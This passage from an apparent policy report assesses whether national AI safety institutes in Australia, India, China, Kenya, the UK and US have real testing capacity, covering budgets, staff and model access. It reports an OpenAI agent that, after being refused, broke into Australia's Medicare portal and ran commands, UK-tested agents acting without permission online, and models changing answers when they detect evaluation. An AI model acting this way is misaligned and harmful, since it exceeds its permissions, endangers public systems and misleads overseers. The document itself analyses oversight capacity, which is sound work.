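They don't give a number of posts either. The UK institute has about £660,000 for each technical employee. At that rate, Australia's budget would support eight people in 2026–27 and six the year after. A team that borrows its tools and much of its processing power could be larger. If half of the budget went on pay and each employee cost a hypothetical A$250,000 a year, A$7.8 million would cover about 16 people, including some policy staff.

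### Who works there, and which models they can test

The head of Australia's institute is Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist who had led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on AI. The government didn't announce her appointment publicly, and independent senator David Pocock asked why at a hearing in the first half of 2026, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*. Ayres told the hearing that the institute was still recruiting and would "get stronger and better over time".

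On the day of the announcement, Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland had called for a leader who focuses on frontier AI, has credibility in Silicon Valley and can negotiate with AI companies for access (EIN Presswire, *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement*, 2025). Conroy's background is in defence, which should help her more with Australia's security agencies than with developers in California, but some of her staff know the AI industry. In a July 2026 speech, *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton mentioned staff who had worked at the UK institute and Google DeepMind, and said Professor Paul Salmon was joining that month to lead research on safety science. Charlton gave no headcount, so outsiders can't compare the number of staff hired with the number planned.

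He also claimed that the institute was "already inside the engine rooms of frontier AI" and had begun to test frontier models with technical partners in its first month. The second claim is plausible because two of the partners had technical staff long before June: CSIRO, the national science agency, and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which handles cybersecurity and signals intelligence. But Charlton named no model and didn't say whether any test took place before a release. *'Deceiving' AI tech to be expanded in Australia*, Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young's report on the speech, attributes the testing to "government agencies", so it is unclear how much of it the institute's own staff did.

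June 2026 was also a bad time for Australia's institute to start, because the American ban on foreign use of the most advanced models cut off Australian researchers and companies. The Australian Academy of Science complained about this in July in *To make AI work for Australia's interests*. Unless the institute had an unreported exemption, the "most powerful models on the planet" that Charlton said it was testing didn't include Anthropic's best for at least part of that time.

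In June the Australian institute's website mentioned memorandums of understanding with frontier AI laboratories, but not which laboratories or what they had agreed to provide. Such memorandums can cover anything from occasional meetings to access to a model without its safeguards. Australia has therefore nominally reached the access stage, but it is unclear how much access its institute has.

Australia has signed agreements with other institutes, one with Canada in May 2026 and one with the UK on 25 May, a week before its own institute opened, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The UK agreement covers joint research, possible staff exchanges and, according to Charlton, sharing good testing practice. With perhaps a dozen specialists, the Australian institute could benefit more from a British engineer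 on loan for six months than from grants of equal value.

The first two research projects also rely on partners. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, is working with the Australian institute on what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. The group may cause harm even if each agent follows its own rules, and a malicious instruction to one agent may spread to others. The project aims to produce a framework for understanding these risks, which later tests could build on. CSIRO, with support from the Australian institute and British partners, leads the second project, on how people can supervise and check very capable AI. Charlton expected results before the end of 2026.

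Conroy intends to cover immediate harms, especially to vulnerable people, as well as frontier risks. Alexander Saeri, also of the University of Queensland, had argued that all of AI's challenges deserve attention but that an institute must focus on risks likely to cause severe or catastrophic harm. Noetel had pointed out that other parts of government already deal with current risks. The UK institute dropped bias from its work in 2025, although it had more than ten times the money. Conroy's wider remit may suit a government that wants public trust, but with so few staff, studies of chatbots and teenagers leave less time for testing new models.

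### The Medicare breach

The institute had been open for 17 days when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government later gave to parliament, reconstructs what happened. (Information Age is the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.)

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers health and welfare payments. It got the server to run its commands without a password, read parts of the internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached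 patients' records.

The company had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't tell Services Australia until 10 September, in an email to an address meant for tips from the public. The agency found the email the next day and confirmed the fault on 15 September. That evening it informed the ASD and took the portal offline.

By 19 September, nine days after the email, nobody had told the AI Safety Institute. That day, someone in the responsible minister's office asked Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of information security, whether he had involved it. He said he hadn't, because his team had been busy verifying the fault, repairing it and looking for other damage. The minister's office suggested sending the institute some advice on the following Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Conroy contacted McDonald soon afterwards.

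So in those first nine days the government did not ask the institute to do anything, and the first suggestion was to inform it rather than to use it. McDonald's reasons are fair, since fixing a vulnerability in a server is ordinary security work and the ASD is far better at it. But one of the institute's three official goals is to help agencies respond to new harms from AI. The agency in this case did not know to call the institute, although any agency that receives a report about an AI agent should.

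It is less clear what the institute could have achieved if it had been called earlier. It could have explained to Services Australia why an agent that is refused may look for another way in, and helped identify other government portals that a similar agent could easily get into. It could also have built a copy of the portal and tested how publicly available models responded to the same refusals. But it would have needed OpenAI's cooperation to examine the agent that did the damage, because that agent existed only inside the company. The institute would have needed the model, the instructions it had received and the record of its actions, and no law obliged OpenAI to hand them over. OpenAI had found the incident in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Even with the company's permission, a dozen specialists could have checked at most a sample of those.

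Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later in September. He gave the urgent review to a taskforce, and the ASD helped with the forensic investigation, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The institute may have contributed to the review, but the government hasn't published the full report.

### A bigger job for the same institute

The institute's task has grown much larger since the breach. On 10 November Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator and binding standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. The regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or don't report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out those checks, according to Information Age's *Australia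 plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

This is close to the division of work that British MPs proposed a week later, with one body to test and another to enforce. If the bill passes, the Australian institute will have statutory backing, which the UK institute lacks. But under present plans, the Australian institute's budget will fall from A$10.5 million to A$7.8 million in July 2027, when preparation for compulsory checks should begin. Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the plan provides for the people who would do the testing.

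In its final report, summarised in Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a parliamentary committee called for more funding and proposed evaluators who work inside AI companies with "employee-like access". An evaluator in each of five companies could take up most of the institute's technical staff. The committee suggested that companies which train their models abroad could meet the requirement through other countries' institutes. That would save money, but the British institute can't promise access it doesn't control, as Anthropic's refusal over Mythos 5.1 showed. As an alternative, Albanese's government wants to persuade companies to train models in Australia, where it expects to have more "access and influence".

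The largest proposal is for up to A$100 million (about £52 million) a year. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, called that a rounding error in a A$735 billion federal budget. It is nearly as much as the UK institute's 2025 plan and about 13 times what Australia has budgeted for the long term. The institute could hardly spend that much in its second year, while it is still hiring its first specialists. Even doubling its budget would stop it from shrinking as the institute's duties grow.

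### India: projects before testers

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025 and described it as a hub with spokes. The hub is a central office within the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, and the spokes are universities and other partners that do much of the research.

India allocated money for AI safety before it set up its institute. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the mission with about ₹104 billion over five years, of which ₹205 million (roughly £2 million), or 0.2%, was for safe and trusted AI. The government may have added to that sum since. In October 2024 the mission chose eight projects, on subjects such as making a model forget data, reducing bias and auditing algorithms. If those eight had shared the entire ₹205 million, each would have received about ₹26 million (£240,000), with nothing left for a central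 testing team.

A university group with a grant to study bias has a fixed subject and an end date, and usually wants a publication, so it can't easily drop the work for a fortnight because a company is about to release a new model. Salaried testers can switch at short notice, and they can also hold a security clearance and keep a developer's secrets. But a network of universities costs little to start and reaches many more people than an office in Delhi could hire. It is also a sensible way to cover India's 22 official languages, in most of which developers have done little safety testing.

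By the end of 2025, India had announced an institute and paid for research, but there was little public evidence of a testing team at the institute's central office. Guidelines that the IT ministry published in November 2025 gave the institute a role in technical advice and safety research. It is unclear how many people the central office employs or whether any developer has given it a model before release. The office could turn the institute's research network into a testing service if it had standing contracts with a few university teams, access to models and some engineers of its own to check the results.

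### China and Kenya

China has grouped existing institutions together, much as France did. The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, as a counterpart to foreign institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. In its early months it mostly represented China in international discussions.

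The association had little visible staff of its own, but some members had more testers than many new institutes will ever hire. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, published a long evaluation of frontier risks in July 2025 under its own name. So China reached the last stage through the association's members, while the association itself was barely past the first. The laboratory also develops AI models, so its evaluations are less independent than a government body's would be. China isn't a member of the international network, so other institutes can't easily compare methods with it there.

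Kenya is in the opposite position, as a member of the network without a large testing body. It took part in the joint exercise of February 2025, which included prompts in Kiswahili. A few people who know the language and local law can do that work well, and membership lets Kenya help shape methods that richer countries would otherwise write alone. But membership doesn't give the government a team that could examine a new model or respond to an incident like the one in Australia.

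### The UK institute at the same age

In late 2026, Australia's institute had been announced a year earlier and had been open for six months. The UK body was at about the same point in May 2024. By then it had released Inspect, its testing software, and it had built its first testing team within four months of Ian Hogarth becoming chair in June 2023.

| Stage | UK | Australia | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
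| Announced | April 2023, as a taskforce | November 2025 | January 2025 | February 2025 |
| Funded | £100 million at the start | A$29.8 million over four years | ₹205 million over five years for all safe and trusted AI | Unclear |
| Led | June 2023 | First half of 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Staffed with testers | 14 researchers in late 2023, over 30 by May 2024 | Some by July 2026, number unclear | Researchers at partner universities | Researchers at member institutions |
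| Given access | Company pledges in November 2023, unevenly kept | Agreements with unnamed laboratories by June 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Publishing its own tests | 2024 | Joint tests so far | Unclear | Members publish under their own names |

Money explains much of the difference between Britain and Australia. Australia's four-year budget is less than a sixth of what the British taskforce received at the start, and the A$3.6 million for its first financial year is under £2 million. Britain also had a deadline, because it was about to host the Bletchley summit and its prime minister wanted something to show there. Google DeepMind was already based in London, so many of the people the taskforce needed lived nearby.

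Australia can use Britain's Inspect testing software instead of writing its own, and it can learn from three years of British tests and mistakes. Its first ten testers should therefore achieve more than Britain's first ten did. They also have more to test, because the models of 2026 can attack a company network. One of them broke into a government website less than three weeks after the institute was set up.

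## How can one tell whether a new institute adds real capacity?

A new institute adds real capacity if it produces findings about AI risks that its government would otherwise lack, and gets them to people who can act on them. It needs staff who can test a model and judge the results, access to a model worth testing, and an official who has to respond to its findings. An institute is nominal if it lacks the staff, money or access to carry out its mission.

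The table sets out the public figures for twelve bodies. "Unknown" doesn't mean zero, and the conversions to pounds are approximate.

| Body | Money a year | Technical staff | Money per technical employee | Legal powers | Access before release | Recent published evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £60m in 2026/27, before the extra £120m | Over 100 | £600,000 at most | None | By agreement, with gaps | Several in 2026, including Mythos Preview |
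| US | $10m (£7.5m) | Unknown; about 30 staff in all | £250,000 at least | None | By agreement | GLM-5.2, mid-2026 |
| EU | Unknown | At least 20 | Unknown | Can demand access, order changes and impose fines | None known | Joint tests, 2025 |
| Canada | C$10m (£5m), over half for outside research | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Unknown | Joint tests, 2025 |
| Japan | ¥8.8bn (£44m), one-off | Unknown; 31 staff in all in April 2026 | Unknown | None | Unknown | Joint tests, 2025 |
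| Singapore | S$10m (£6m) for the whole centre | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Unknown | Joint tests, 2025 |
| South Korea | Unknown | 6 evaluators | Unknown | None; the science ministry enforces the law | Unknown | Joint tests, 2025 |
| France | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None | Unknown | Joint tests, 2025 |
| Australia | A$10.5m (£5.5m) in 2026–27 | Unknown | Unknown | None; bill planned for 2027 | Agreements with unnamed developers | Joint tests, 2025, before it opened |
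| India | ₹41m (£0.4m) for all safe and trusted AI | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Unknown | None known |
| China | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Unknown | By a member laboratory, July 2025 |
| Kenya | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Joint tests, 2025 |

Only Britain and the United States have enough figures to calculate a rate per technical employee. The British rate is a maximum because the staff count is a lower limit, and the American rate is a minimum because some of the 30 people counted probably don't do technical work. For most of the newer bodies, the public figures don't show whether a testing team exists.

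### Published ways of measuring institutes

There doesn't seem to be an accepted test of an institute's capacity. The closest is an index in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which uses public information up to 31 August 2026 to grade 24 countries on 22 indicators, from S (the best) to D. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and researchers at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the writing.

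A country gets a grade of S for safety research if it has a national research institution or programme, dedicated public funding, an official method for assessing AI risks, and a public report since 2024. A small office could meet all four conditions without testing any models. Eleven of the 24 countries got one of the top two grades.

The red-teaming indicator is stricter, because the top grade requires published tests of specific models or systems. But tests by any domestic institution count, and the researchers also looked at companies' own safety reports. A country with a large AI developer could therefore do well with no government testers. The World Internet Conference says its grades aren't a ranking, and they were meant to describe countries rather than institutes. The indicators for organisation, funding and research don't measure how many people can run a test.

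*The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) treats compatibility between members' frameworks as a key measure of the international network's success. That is a sensible test of a network, but an institute could pass it by adopting the other members' methods and never using them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) assesses legitimacy and resilience, among other qualities. It rates the UK institute as "strained" on both because ministers created it without a law and changed its scope for political reasons. Budget and staff figures would not reveal that weakness.

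### Seven questions to ask

The questions below cover both an institute's resources and its work. An institute that can't produce the documents may still be doing good work, but the public has to take that on trust.

| Question | Where to find the answer | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| How much can it spend on its own work each year? | A budget for each year, with grants shown separately | Only a total for several years |
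| How many technical staff are in post? | A staff table in full-time equivalents, with vacancies and leavers | A count of approved posts, or of researchers at partner universities |
| Which unreleased models can it test? | A list of models with the dates of access and release | A memorandum that doesn't mention early access |
| Does it have compute and secure facilities? | Contracts or reserved hours, and an outside security check | Testers use only the public version of a chatbot |
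| Who has to respond to a finding? | A written procedure with named posts and deadlines | Reports go on a website and nobody has to reply |
| Who can stop or change its work? | The founding law, publication policy and register of interests | A minister or developer can block a report without giving reasons |
| What has it found that nobody else had? | Its evaluations, with dates and methods | It mostly summarises other people's tests |

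A new institute adds real capacity only if its funding pays for its own work and lasts. Canada's institute has C$10 million a year, but only C$4.6 million without the share for outside researchers. Japan's has a much larger sum, but no guarantee of further funding once that ends.

Advertised pay is an early clue to whether an institute will fill its technical posts. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists base pay of $52,000 to $109,000 for senior technical roles at the EU AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK institute. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, pays technical staff $200,000 to $340,000. Leading AI companies pay senior experts in their European offices $241,000 to $422,000, and some more than $724,000, before any shares. A new institute that offers ordinary civil service salaries will probably take much longer to hire testers than policy officers.

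An institute's access to new models can change within weeks. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK institute new models until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. In a letter published that month, the institute wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

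By October the institute was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he was confident of testing the latest generation, but that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A signed agreement is therefore weak evidence of capacity unless there is also a dated list of the models the institute received.

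A new institute needs secure facilities as well as compute. Tests of a model's knowledge of weapons produce answers that nobody should publish, and tests of agents need a network that the agents can't leave. The UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers, whereas *Regulating AI Agents* describes the EU AI Office's plans for compute as unclear. But agents in the UK institute's tests still acted without permission on the live internet, so an outside check of the test environment is better evidence of capacity than the amount of compute.

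An institute also needs a clear procedure for reporting what it finds. In May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the institute's analysis of models before release had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. The testers may have missed the problem, but they may also never have received that version of Grok, or the company may have ignored their warning. A procedure that set out who receives a warning, and when they must answer, would let Parliament find out which of these happened.

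An institute's own department can put pressure on it. The US centre belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth, and Transformer reported that some members of Congress see a conflict between that mission and the centre's safety work. H.R. 9363, the bill to put the centre into law, would require a study of moving it out of its parent agency. An institute without legal powers also depends on companies' goodwill, and pressure from them is harder to see. The clearest safeguard would be a published rule that developers may correct errors and remove secrets from a report, but may not change its conclusions.

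AI companies have begun to hire their own outside evaluators. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if they do. A government institute may be more independent, since a company can limit an outside firm's access or drop the firm, but a company can also refuse an institute whose access is voluntary. The institute has a better claim to adding capacity where it can use classified intelligence, or where it studies something no company would pay to find out, such as how well a model's safeguards work in Kiswahili.

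### What an institute can borrow

A new institute can rent compute by the hour from commercial suppliers, use the free Inspect testing software, learn methods from the international network, and borrow a protected room from a security agency. Other institutes may also lend it staff. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. They agreed to hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods, but only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The British agreement with Australia is just as tentative, so it makes sense to count lent staff only once they arrive.

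Borrowing from other institutes also takes work. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), published before the network first met, warned that collaboration takes staff time and capacity, and possibly money. A team of six that joins every working group may have no staff left to test models.

Staff who can judge test results are much harder to replace. Suppose a contractor reports that an AI agent booked the right flight in 95 of 100 attempts. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that checking only the final booking can miss a huge mistake along the way. Someone at the institute has to ask for the record of each step, read enough to spot such mistakes, and decide whether the test was any good. A contractor can't be trusted to do that for its own work, and a colleague from another institute can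 help for only a few months.

An institute would also struggle to use another's access to an unreleased model, since the developer presumably permits only the institute that signed the agreement. Such access is essential for an institute that has to warn its government before a model is released. An institute that studies languages or local industries can do a lot with open-weight models, which it can use without asking the developer.

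Every institute needs a way to reach someone who can act, and this costs almost nothing. During the Medicare breach, Services Australia did not tell the Australian institute for at least nine days, a delay that a phone number and an instruction to use it would have prevented.

An institute can operate without legal protection for some time, as the UK institute has for three years. But an institute that ministers can quickly close or redirect will have more trouble keeping staff and publishing results that embarrass those ministers.

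### What £6 million a year buys

As an illustration, suppose a government gives its institute £6 million a year, close to what the institutes in Australia, Canada and Singapore have. If the institute spends 40% (£2.4 million) on compute, contractors and overheads, including managers and policy staff, it has £3.6 million left for technical staff. It can employ 24 of them if each costs £150,000 a year, including pension and taxes, or 14 if each costs £250,000.

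If these extra costs add 50% to a salary, the £150,000 covers a salary of £100,000 (about $133,000), near the bottom of the UK institute's range for senior technical roles. The £250,000 covers a salary of about £167,000 ($222,000), near the bottom of METR's range. The institute can therefore have a larger team on British pay or a smaller one on non-profit pay, but it can't match the companies' pay in either case.

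Both teams are large for their budget compared with the UK institute, which spends £600,000 per technical employee. At that rate, £6 million would support only ten technical employees. The hypothetical institute can employ more for the same money because it gives no grants and has few policy staff.

One can estimate how many models such a team could test by looking at the UK institute when it was small. It had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, and Mohanty and Bharadwaj reported in June that it had tested five models, or roughly eight a year. If each test takes six people four weeks, eight tests use 960 working days. That would be 18% of the year for a team of 24, which has about 5,300 working days, and 31% for a team of 14.

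Developers don't space out their releases, so tests can overlap even if the total workload looks manageable. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both came out in September 2026. Two tests at once would need 12 people, which is half of the larger team and nearly all of the smaller one. Unless developers give plenty of notice, the smaller team would have to cut one test short.

The UK institute's work gives an idea of what else a team of 24 could keep up:

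- It could run a cyber evaluation like that of Mythos Preview if another institute lent it the simulated network.
- It could red-team safeguards in its own languages and repeat a sample of another institute's tests.
- It could run a persuasion study with a university every year or two.
- It could keep two or three people free to advise ministers and to help agencies after an incident.

The same team couldn't produce anything like the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but it could track one or two of that report's five fields and rely on partners for the rest.

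With 14 people, the institute would have to choose between testing models before release and specialising in local languages and industries. Departures would also hurt it more. If three people left in a year, a team of 14 would lose more than a fifth of its testers, while a team of 24 would lose an eighth.

### Objections

An institute's budget and headcount don't measure the quality of its work, since ten excellent testers can find more than fifty average ones. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that frontier models can tell with up to 80% accuracy when they are being evaluated, and change their answers. A test that ignores this could make a dangerous model look safe, however many people run it. Better signs of quality are that another team gets the same result, that developers credit the institute with finding faults they then repaired, and that the institute explains how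 it checked whether the model behaved differently under test.

Some of the most valuable work may be secret. In January 2026 Narayan declined to tell Parliament whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, because the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing. Nine months later he named Gemini 4 Argon as one of the models in testing, so the government is evidently willing to name models when the news is good. A parliamentary committee or the state auditor could review the sensitive details in private and publish a short statement on whether the work exists and who acted on it. If an institute refuses such a review, readers have no reason to credit it with secret successes.

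A small country may need only people who can read other institutes' results and explain what they mean locally. Three such people at £250,000 each would cost £750,000 a year, and they could tell the electricity company what a new British cyber evaluation means for its control systems. That would be real capacity by the definition above, though the team would be small for an institute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity to engage with AI research, so not every government already has such people.

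But the readers depend on somebody else testing the model and publishing the result, which Britain couldn't do for Mythos 5.1. They would also need to practise testing, for example by repeating a published test on an open-weight model once or twice a year, or they would struggle to spot a weak method. Governments and businesses may also expect more than reading, so a government that wants only readers should say so at the start. When Australia announced its institute, Lundie (2025), in *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute*, told companies to expect that regulators would be able to test individual AI systems with the institute's help.

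### Is the UK institute a fair yardstick?

The UK institute's budget is an outlier, and almost every other institute fails when measured against it, including some that do useful work. Iyer (2024) suggested in *From Safety to Innovation* that later institutes, especially in developing countries, might give more weight to innovation and the benefits of AI. A team that checks whether a health chatbot works in Hindi may be what India needs, and comparing its work with the UK institute's cyber tests would miss its value. The EU AI Office differs from both because it has to defend its findings against a company's lawyers.

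Dividing an institute's budget by its country's population shows how much the country is willing to pay, but not how much testing it gets, because a frontier model takes as much work to test in Singapore as in London. Britain's £60 million is about 87p for each of its 69 million people, and Singapore's £6 million is about £1 for each of its 6 million. Singapore therefore spends more per person, although its total budget is a tenth of Britain's.

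The UK institute is also a flawed example to copy, because it has neither a statutory basis nor guaranteed access to AI models. A bigger budget wouldn't give another government's institute either of these.

The UK institute is still the best source on how much work it takes to test a model. It has published enough about its tests, such as the number of attempts and the length of each attack, for others to estimate what they would cost. But a new institute should compare its budget with those of bodies that have similar means and a similar job. Australia, for example, can compare its budget with Canada's and Singapore's.

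### The questions applied to the UK institute and the US centre

The UK institute does well on most of the questions. Its budget is public for each year to 2029/30, although the Treasury hasn't said when the extra £120 million will arrive. It has over 100 technical staff, but an annual figure for how many leave would help show whether it keeps them. Its compute is secure for now, but an outside body needs to check how well it controls the agents it tests.

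The UK AI Security Institute largely passes the test of access, since it has Gemini 4 Argon, though it apparently never received Mythos 5.1. Its findings reach ministers quickly, as the April letter to businesses showed, but no developer has to act on them. It does best on original findings. According to The Indian Express, it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, so without it no non-US government would have had its own results.

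The UK institute is not protected from political pressure. Ministers can change its remit by letter, and a foreign government can ask developers to withhold their models from it. Neither problem has ruined its work so far, but more money wouldn't solve them.

The US centre fails several of these criteria, mainly for reasons other than its small size. Its $10 million is enough for a useful team. It has well-regarded testers, although some have left, and it is better placed than any foreign institute to get American models. Judged only on money, staff and access, it would seem to make a modest but real addition to the government's knowledge.

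The US institute's findings seem to have had little influence on the June decision about Mythos and Fable. The institute also isn't protected from political pressure, since the White House removed its director and told it to stop publishing.

The public record only partly shows whether the centre has made original findings, because it may have found faults that nobody disclosed. Congress could settle this by asking, in private if necessary, for an example of a fault that the centre found first and the name of the official who acted on it.
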